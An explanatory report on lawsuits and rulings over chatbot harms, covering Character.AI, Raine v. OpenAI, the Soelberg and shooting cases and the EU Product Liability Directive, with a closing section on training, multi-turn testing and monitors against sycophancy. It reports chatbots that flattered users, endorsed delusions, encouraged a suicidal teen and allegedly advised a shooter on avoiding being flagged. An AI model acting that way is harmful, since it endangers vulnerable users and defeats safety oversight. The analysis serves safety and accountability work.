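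Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for role-play with fictional characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, by the lawyer Rinkerman (2026), reproduces some of their messages from the court's opinion. The chatbot asked Sewell to stay faithful to it. In their last exchange, in 2024, he asked what would happen if he came home right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king." He then died by suicide.

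His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that product liability did not apply to a service or to ideas. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead.

Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products in product liability cases. In one earlier case, a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. In another, a Lyft driver hit someone, and the court treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from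 defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

Conway ruled only that Garcia's allegations about causation were sufficient at that stage, not that the chatbot had caused the death. To claim for a failure to warn, Garcia had to allege that the missing warning led to the death. She alleged that if she had known of the dangers, she would have kept her son off the app and looked for other help.

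The ruling also matters for firms that supply models to other companies. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to Character.AI and helped build it into the app. Conway held that this was enough to sue Google as a component maker, and that Garcia's allegations about what Google knew could support an aiding-and-abetting claim.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. According to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, Character.AI and Google did not disclose the terms or admit liability. The ruling remains one trial judge's view, which other judges may follow or ignore.

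### Is a chatbot a product?

Conway's distinction works well for some faults. Garcia complained, for example, that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, which would be a fault regardless of what its chatbots wrote. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because a flattering reply consists of words but the tendency to flatter comes from how the developer trained the model.

In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court in California refused to treat the book's contents as a product because it feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as they use a compass. People use chatbots in both ways. Discussing the meaning of life with one is more like reading a book, while asking it to check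 a calculation is more like using a chart.

OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not a product. In a November 2026 filing described in Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), its lawyers called it a changing online service rather than a fixed, tangible product. A widow suing over the Florida State University shooting points out that OpenAI itself has called ChatGPT a product, but this proves little because companies also use the word for services, as banks do for savings accounts.

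A better argument for treating an AI system as a product is that the reasons for strict liability apply to it. The company designs one system for hundreds of millions of people, can test it in ways users cannot, and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers. A tendency to agree with users also resembles an ordinary design fault because it appears across subjects, so the same model may support a belief in a new mathematics in one conversation and a suspicion about the neighbours in another.

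The best reason for caution is that strict liability could apply to almost any sentence that someone acts on. If a company had to pay whenever a reply contributed to a harm, it might stop its chatbot from discussing grief, illness or suicide, and some users would lose help they need. Conway's approach avoids part of this problem by requiring a defect in the system, so one bad sentence alone would not make the company liable.

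### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment can bar damages as well as criminal penalties. American courts have dismissed suits that blamed songs, films and games for suicide or violence, and Character Technologies relied on those cases. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output was speech.

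One objection is that people may have a right to read a text regardless of what produced it. A court that accepts this would have to decide how much protection the text deserves. Even human speakers do not have absolute protection, as Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for her words to Conrad Roy shows. OpenAI's lawyers have raised the First Amendment in both groups of shooting cases. In *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, Capriel (2026) reports that the Florida widow disputes this defence.

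Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, is a separate defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a threat on Facebook, the victim generally can't sue Facebook as though it had written the threat. The defence seems weaker for a chatbot, because its replies come from the company's own system. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said they don't think it covers generative AI. A company could argue that the user's prompt supplied the information. That argument is more plausible when the chatbot only repeats a user's belief than when it adds to it. A transcript that shows who introduced an idea could therefore matter for this defence as well as for causation.

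### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT had design faults and that OpenAI failed to warn of the dangers. They bring each claim under both strict liability and negligence.

Adam's parents fault GPT-4o, the model he used, for its memory of personal details, human-like manner, sycophancy, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations. They say that OpenAI meant these features to foster dependence. They also allege that OpenAI changed its instructions for the model twice. In May 2024, the company allegedly stopped requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead told it to keep the conversation going without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its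 list of prohibited content and asked only for extra care.

The second change matters for causation because the parents allege that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If the figures are right, they could mean that the change made things worse or that Adam wrote more because his condition was deteriorating.

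OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's November 2025 court filing. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing its safeguards.

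The referrals are evidence in OpenAI's favour, since they may show that the safeguards often worked. But a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then weaken a user's reason for living in its next message. At 300 chats a day, 100 referrals over seven months would also be a small fraction of the total. The referrals could also help the parents' case by showing that the system repeatedly detected a danger and continued the conversation.

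Adam's history makes it more likely that he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, but a victim's vulnerability alone does not excuse a wrongdoer. The argument about terms of use seems weakest, because California expects manufacturers to design for misuse they could reasonably foresee, and a company that knows teenagers use its product can foresee that some will ignore the terms.

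No jury has heard the case. The parents' lawyers chose which messages to quote, and OpenAI says the full chat history supports its account, so a fair judgement needs the whole record.

### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case to 11 others, including Allan Brooks's suit, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Murphy found the cases complex, recommended that a single court in San Francisco handle them, and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the plan, while the Raines and the estate of a woman killed by her son opposed it. The order does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective.

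The lawyers who asked for coordination described eight of the cases. Five of these involve deaths and two involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The people who died were aged 16 to 48.

Four of the eight also rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety law counts as a failure to take care. They cite California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That claim looks difficult to prove because the word "deliberately" requires intent. If ChatGPT cannot have intentions, the plaintiffs must show that a person at OpenAI intended to aid or encourage suicide, and carelessness about what a model might write would not be enough.

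*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expected them to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after conversations with ChatGPT. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

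### The Soelberg cases

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her. This suit is now one of the coordinated cases. Emily Lyons, a representative of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court later in the same month as the first suit.

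Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was sane, that people he knew wanted to kill him and that his mother was spying on him. In a passage quoted in Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the lawyers claim, in the language of the but-for test, that the deaths would not have happened but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT. They also report that he had struggled with alcohol after a divorce, so whether the deaths would have happened anyway is likely to be a central question.

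OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause this suit because the state case covered the same events. He refused on 13 April 2026. Federal courts may give way to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances (Daily Journal, 2026), and Seeborg doubted that the state case would settle everything in the federal one. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death may be a different question from whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide.

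In the case covered by Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the judge ruled only that the federal claims could proceed alongside the state case, though the headline could suggest that he had endorsed them. His five-page decision did not settle whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it was defective or whether it contributed to either death.

His reasoning does identify a difference between the suits. A jury in the mother's case would have to decide whether OpenAI is liable for another person's violence, while a jury in the son's case would have to decide how far OpenAI is liable for what its own user did to himself. The son's estate cannot claim that he played no part in the harm.

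### A jury's view of interactive design

*K.G.M. v. Meta* is the closest thing to a jury decision about an interactive system that adapts to its user. K.G.M., a young woman known in the press as Kaley, began using Instagram at nine. She claimed that features of Instagram and YouTube had drawn her into compulsive use and harmed her mental health. The features included infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, and autoplay, which starts the next video by itself.

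The companies argued before trial that the content K.G.M. saw had caused any harm, and that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected them from claims about that content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this in the Superior Court of California's *Minute Order* (2025). She reasoned that a feature that makes someone watch more content may still cause harm of its own. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, and an expert had concluded that such features could cause injuries like hers. Kuhl left the jury to decide what had actually caused her injuries.

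Kuhl treated who began a pattern and what kept it going as separate questions. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. had chosen Instagram because she liked what she saw there. Kuhl accepted that this might be relevant, but found evidence that "the manner in which Instagram interacted with K.G.M. over time" had also contributed. The same distinction applies when a user brings a suspicion to a chatbot.

In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. In California, a jury in a negligence case asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct does not have to be the only cause, so a design can meet this standard even if a plaintiff's family, school or temperament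 also contributed.

The percentages add up to 100 because they compare only the two companies' shares of fault. They do not show that social media caused all of K.G.M.'s distress, or how much of it came from her family life, which Meta had blamed. The jury assigned the shares by judgement, not by calculating causal effects.

A California jury can assign part of the fault to an injured user, even in a strict liability case. If a jury valued the user's losses at $1 million and found the chatbot company 60 per cent at fault and the user 40 per cent, the user would receive $600,000. The jury can therefore hold an adult user partly responsible for their choices without excusing the company.

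Both companies said they would appeal, so the verdict may not last. It also leaves open the main question about chatbots. The claims against Meta and YouTube that went to trial were for negligence and failure to warn, so the jury did not have to decide whether either platform was a product. Kuhl allowed the design claims because the features affected users "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". The same reasoning might cover a chatbot's memory or its prompts to continue a conversation, but its agreement with a delusion is harder to separate from content. Chatbot plaintiffs may have less trouble with Section 230 than K.G.M. did, because the company's own system wrote the words. They may have more trouble with free speech, because they are complaining about the words themselves.

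### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

In some cases the chatbot's user harms someone else. The victims did not choose to use the product, so they can't be blamed for using it carelessly. But the user's crime is the direct cause of the injury, and courts do not usually require people to protect strangers from third parties. The main exceptions are when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the third party, or helped create the danger.

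In May 2026, the widow of Tiru Chabba sued OpenAI. Chabba was one of two men killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Rinkerman's summary, his widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, assured him that he was sane and gave him information he used to plan the attack. She also claims that the design lacked a proper way to refer dangerous conversations to a human, and alleges negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who hands a dangerous object to a person unfit to have it.

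OpenAI answered that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, Field (2026) reported that the company had asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that OpenAI had also asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims.

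The point about factual information is persuasive only against the claim that ChatGPT gave Ikner an opportunity. A library isn't responsible for a murder just because the killer looked up a fact there. But the widow also alleges that ChatGPT strengthened a delusion that gave him a reason to kill. If it did, the information was only part of its contribution.

The suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, depend more on what OpenAI's staff knew. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. In April, Michigan Public (2026) reported the first seven federal suits, which accused the company of negligence and of providing a defective product.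 By November there were 41, including suits by the provincial government and the school district.

The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that they also allege that officials responsible for public relations overruled the safety team. OpenAI disputes this version of its decision and says that the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

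Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported dozens of motions to dismiss in September. One argument against OpenAI is that it had the same duty as a psychotherapist under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and later did so. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. In November, OpenAI replied that it should not have to meet this standard, with its lawyers noting that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

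OpenAI is clearly right about the licence. A therapist is also trained to assess threats and knows the patient. A company that reported every violent fantasy would send the police to many harmless people. OpenAI says that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three.

However, the plaintiffs may not need the comparison with therapists. If ChatGPT's replies made the shooter more dangerous, they can argue that OpenAI had a separate duty because it helped create the risk. If staff had identified a real threat, as alleged, the harm would also have been easier to foresee. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged again.

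The logs may soon provide better evidence. OpenAI wanted to keep them sealed, but the judge ordered their release on 8 December with some redactions. She said a central issue in the cases is how the chatbot responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. Her ruling concerns public access to the logs, not liability. The judge also scheduled a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to have the case tried in British Columbia.

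Newer suits make similar claims. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes an allegation that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him.

A jury in such a case may divide fault among very different parties. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter*, a 1991 California case about an attack outside a bar with poor security, the jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to the attacker, 20 to the bar and 5 to the victim. The appeals court let the bar pay only its share of the damages for pain and suffering. A chatbot company might likewise have to pay something even if the jury blamed the killer for most of the harm.

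### The suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products encouraged delusions, assisted with violence or suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. They cite its products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

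A claim about misleading statements avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. In a case like Raine, the parents must show that the chatbot contributed to one particular death. A state that sues over deceptive marketing usually only has to show that the company's claims were likely to mislead consumers. It can use evidence from many conversations without proving what would have happened to any one user. Such a suit can lead to penalties and court orders, but a state could win without the court deciding whether ChatGPT caused any user's delusions.

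So far these are allegations. Nine state courts may now consider much the same facts under different laws, and they could reach different answers.

### Rules against blaming the machine

Courts and legislators have been clearer about one defence. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

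Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In February 2024 he ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

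The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also much simpler than a delusional spiral, because one false statement led to one purchase and the loss was easy to calculate. But it shows that a chatbot can help cause a loss without reducing the liability of the company that deployed it. Moffatt's conduct did not defeat his claim either. Air Canada said that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

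California put a similar rule into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute therefore covers deployers as well as developers.

AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI system itself, but they can still offer evidence that the system made no difference, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault. It would therefore not prevent OpenAI from relying on Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

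### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. This settles by legislation part of what American judges are deciding case by case. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

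Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person need not prove fault, but must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and the effects of any ability to keep learning after release. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A psychotic episode could qualify, but loneliness or a damaged marriage probably would not.

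The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

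It is unclear how much this would help someone with a delusion. Their lawyers could argue that a false belief that grew while a chatbot kept endorsing it is typical of sycophancy. The company could answer that people develop such beliefs without chatbots and that the research has not established how often sycophancy causes them.

The dispute over whether a chatbot's words count as a product may also recur under the directive. Its introductory text states that information is not a product and that the directive's rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A company could argue that a chatbot's reply is such information. A claimant could respond, much as Garcia's lawyers did, that the defect lies in the software that produced the reply.

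A court may reduce a company's liability if the injured person was also at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage. So if a companion app harmed a user, the app's maker could not reduce what it owed the user by blaming the firm that supplied the model, though the two firms could divide the cost between themselves afterwards.

The directive will not apply to claims about a chatbot as it was in 2025. But a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, counts as placing the product on the market again. Companies update their chatbots often, so the new rules may soon cover services that people in Europe have used for years.

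## What should developers build and monitor differently?

Lawsuits usually start after someone has been harmed, but developers can interrupt a feedback loop while it is still forming. They can intervene during training, in each reply, as a conversation grows long, when the product stores details for later sessions, and when a user needs help from another person. These interventions depend on one another. For example, starting a new chat does little good if the memory feature brings the old belief back into it.

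### Training on more than approval

Training on approval can teach a model to flatter, so one remedy is to reward something else. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company changed GPT-5 that October. Staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. Outside clinicians reviewed the company's definitions and wrote ideal replies, and OpenAI trained the model further. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, combines people's ratings with training data based on its view of how Claude should behave.

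Clinicians reviewing difficult conversations found that the new GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52 per cent fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer about emotional reliance. OpenAI's automated tests showed a larger change, with the share of acceptable replies in difficult mental health conversations rising from 27 per cent for the previous GPT-5 to 92 per cent for the new one.

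The automated result deserves less trust because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to score it. OpenAI also built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates do not reflect ordinary use. Kirgis and colleagues provide some outside support for the improvement, having found that GPT-5 behaved much better in October 2025 than in August. But all of these figures describe the models' replies, not what happened to users.

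The main drawback is that users may like the product less. Naveed and Fain's participants gave their lowest ratings to the version that put accuracy first. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and testers sometimes felt it went too far.

A company that earns money from frequent use has a reason to stop short of that point. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. Publishing which user signals companies train on, and how much each one changes the model's sycophancy, would help.

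### Disagreeing without driving the user away

A user who feels contradicted may defend their belief harder or switch to a more agreeable chatbot. To avoid this, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls for the model to acknowledge the user's emotions without affirming or escalating an ungrounded belief.

In one of its examples, a user writes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. The recommended reply is to ask whether he has ever had a thought that the newscasters did not mention. The question prompts him to look for evidence against his belief, which the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle rarely offered. If the user is also distressed, the recommended reply is more direct. The chatbot declines to list reasons why the newscasters might be targeting him, explains that such experiences can be a symptom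 of stress, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts.

These replies are hard to word well. The first one includes the line "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link" between the user's thoughts and the broadcasts, which he could easily take as agreement. OpenAI's announcement of the October update included a sample reply to a frightened user with the flat statement that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. Contradicting an established delusion is not an effective way to treat it, but a plain answer may help someone who is still in doubt, as Allan Brooks was.

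Clinicians do not agree on the best reply either. OpenAI reports that its experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. With only two possible verdicts, raters choosing at random would agree about half the time. Researchers could compare a gentle question with a plain correction in a randomised trial, and measure how firmly people held the belief a week later. Such a trial could be ethical, because clinicians consider both approaches reasonable.

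A cautious reply can also be wrong. A man who thinks his employer is reading his messages may be correct, in which case he needs advice about privacy more than advice about stress.

### Why tests of single replies miss gradual escalation

In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that her phone gets warm at night. The chatbot lists several possible causes, including spyware. She asks who could install spyware, and it says usually someone with access to the phone. She mentions that her husband charges it for her, and the chatbot offers to help her log his movements. A grader who saw only one of these exchanges might find nothing seriously wrong with it, even though together they lead her from asking about a warm phone to spying on her husband.

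Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm show that judging a model by single replies can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single, clearly risky messages, and its successor, Opus 4.5, to 98.6 per cent. In conversations of many turns, the figures were 56 and 86 per cent. A company that used only the first test would have thought the older model almost always responded appropriately. The two tests used different scenarios and criteria, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

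Rare errors also become likely over many replies. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in 1 per cent of its replies, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one endorsement in 300 replies is about 95 per cent. Real replies are not independent, since one endorsement tends to lead to others.

A test over many turns therefore needs features that a test of single replies lacks.

- It should include a simulated user who reacts to the model, since fixed messages cannot show whether a better reply would have changed the conversation.
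- It should also replay real conversations, because simulated users sometimes behave in ways that no person would.
- Some conversations should run to hundreds of messages, as DelusionEval's results suggest.
- The user should express doubt at several points, so that graders can see whether the model encourages or removes it.
- Researchers should test the product as sold, with its memory and standing instructions. Anthropic left out Claude's standing instructions to see the model's own tendencies, which helps its engineers but doesn't show what users get.
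- Some of the users should be healthy people with unusual interests, such as novelists or mystics, so that a model cannot pass by treating everyone as ill.
- Graders should score the whole conversation, including how far the belief moved and who introduced each step.

### Recovering after a bad reply

A developer also needs to know whether a model can change direction once a conversation has gone wrong. Anthropic tests this by giving a new model a real conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. The new model continues the conversation as if those replies were its own.

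In conversations about mental health and self-harm, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.1. In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the model trained to push back. Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. The sycophancy scores are hard to interpret, though, because Anthropic did not select conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

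OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the model's own earlier messages no authority, so a model should not keep supporting a belief just because it has already done so. But the model still receives those messages, which makes the rule harder to follow.

Removing those messages might be more reliable. The product could summarise the user's claim and send it to a fresh copy of the model with no history, much as Brooks did with his second Gemini chat. The summary has to be neutral, because his leading description in the first chat drew praise. This would use more computing power, and users working on a long project would dislike losing the earlier context. It also needs testing, since one man's experience is very little evidence.

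When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the model's length limit, the software cuts part of it and prioritises the newest and most relevant parts. This could make a spiral worse, because the newest messages may be the most delusional and the lost ones may contain the user's original doubts.

OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions. A break gives people time to sleep or talk to someone else, and the reminders cost the company little. But they are easy to dismiss, and a user who does take a break returns to the same conversation. OpenAI has also begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models. That could interrupt a run of bad replies, though the safer model would still have to continue a conversation that contains them.

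A separate program can check conversations for problems that build up slowly. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a monitor for one-sided emotional attachments. After every message, Claude Opus 4.1 reread the whole conversation and judged five times whether such an attachment was present. The researchers tested the monitor on 30 invented conversations, of which ten showed an attachment, ten showed only sycophancy and ten showed neither.

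When the monitor blocked a conversation only if all five judgements agreed, it caught all ten attachments and raised no false alarms. When three were enough, it wrongly blocked six sycophantic conversations. When one was enough, it wrongly blocked nine sycophantic conversations and three ordinary ones.

These results are promising, but the evidence is weak. With so few conversations, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 74 per cent, and the false alarm rate as high as about 14 per cent. Claude also wrote the conversations that it judged. Most importantly, the invented attachments were obvious from the start. The monitor caught them within the first three exchanges, one of them from the user's opening message, so we can learn little from the experiment about slow escalation. The method also processed about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot.

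### Memory between sessions

Memory can undo the benefit of a new chat. If the product stores "the user has discovered a new mathematics", the next conversation starts with the delusion recorded as fact. Jain and colleagues found that a stored profile made some models considerably more agreeable, while Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats did not make their chatbot more appealing. These results suggest that memory can add risk without adding much emotional benefit, although it is clearly useful for practical work.

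Developers could store such a claim as something the user believes and record any evidence against it. They could also keep memory out of conversations about the user's beliefs or health unless the user asks for it, and let users see and delete what the product has stored. The evidence for these measures is indirect, because the studies compared models with and without a user's history and did not test safer kinds of memory.

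Forgetting can also be dangerous, because a chatbot with no memory may treat a question about medicines as harmless even if the user described a suicide plan the day before. A developer might therefore want a chatbot to forget the content of a delusion but remember a sign of danger, which means storing some of the most sensitive information a user can reveal. The *Model Spec* does not settle this, because it covers how the model behaves and leaves memory and monitoring to other policies.

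### Referral to other people

A chatbot cannot visit a user, notice that he has stopped eating or take away a weapon, so some problems need help from another person. On Claude's website, a small model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction. When it finds them, a banner shows local helplines and other support from a service covering more than 170 countries. OpenAI has also expanded access to crisis hotlines.

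Neither company reported in these announcements how many people called for help or what happened to them. That would be the most useful evidence, since a referral works only if someone acts on it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before his death. Without reading conversations, a company could count how many users open the helpline's page. Finding out what happens next would require users' consent and the helpline's cooperation.

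Repeated referrals may also feel dismissive. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, warns against training a model to always recommend professional help on emotional topics. Anthropic fears that this would teach the model to care more about protecting itself than helping the person.

When a user has become dependent on a chatbot, referring them to a friend may be better than referring them to a hotline. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers AI to real people says that the chatbot should add to what other people give, and asks what makes talking to it easier. If the user has no friends to return to, the chatbot may have to help them find some.

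### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates give the best public view of how often users show signs of serious trouble.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
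| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The company defined each sign in its guides and used automated detection to estimate how common it was in real conversations. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially. The categories overlap, so the numbers of people in each can't be added to get a total.

Such rare signs are hard to count accurately. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates.

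A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over time. The yearly total could range from 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. The harm may differ too, since someone who shows signs for months is more likely to be in a spiral than someone who mentions a strange idea once.

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 counts people who showed possible signs of mental illness. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly describes them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. To learn whether ChatGPT worsens people's mental health, OpenAI would have to study how users change over time. It could check, for example, whether signs of delusion became less common among existing users after the October update.

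OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests for models. It has also adopted principles for users under 18, with stronger safeguards and encouragement to seek trusted support offline. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* lists further changes, including parental controls and a tool that predicts a user's age and applies stricter settings to accounts that probably belong to minors. These changes do little for an adult like Brooks.

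### How two companies define the chatbot's duties

OpenAI and Anthropic both oppose flattery, but they enforce the rule differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes avoiding sycophancy a default that users can override, for instance by asking only for praise of a poem, but no user or outside company can switch off its ban on encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution calls flattery "corrosive" and asks the model to engage critically with speculative ideas instead of giving empty validation, which is roughly what Brooks needed. Its short list of absolute prohibitions covers matters such as weapons of mass destruction, but not encouraging delusions.

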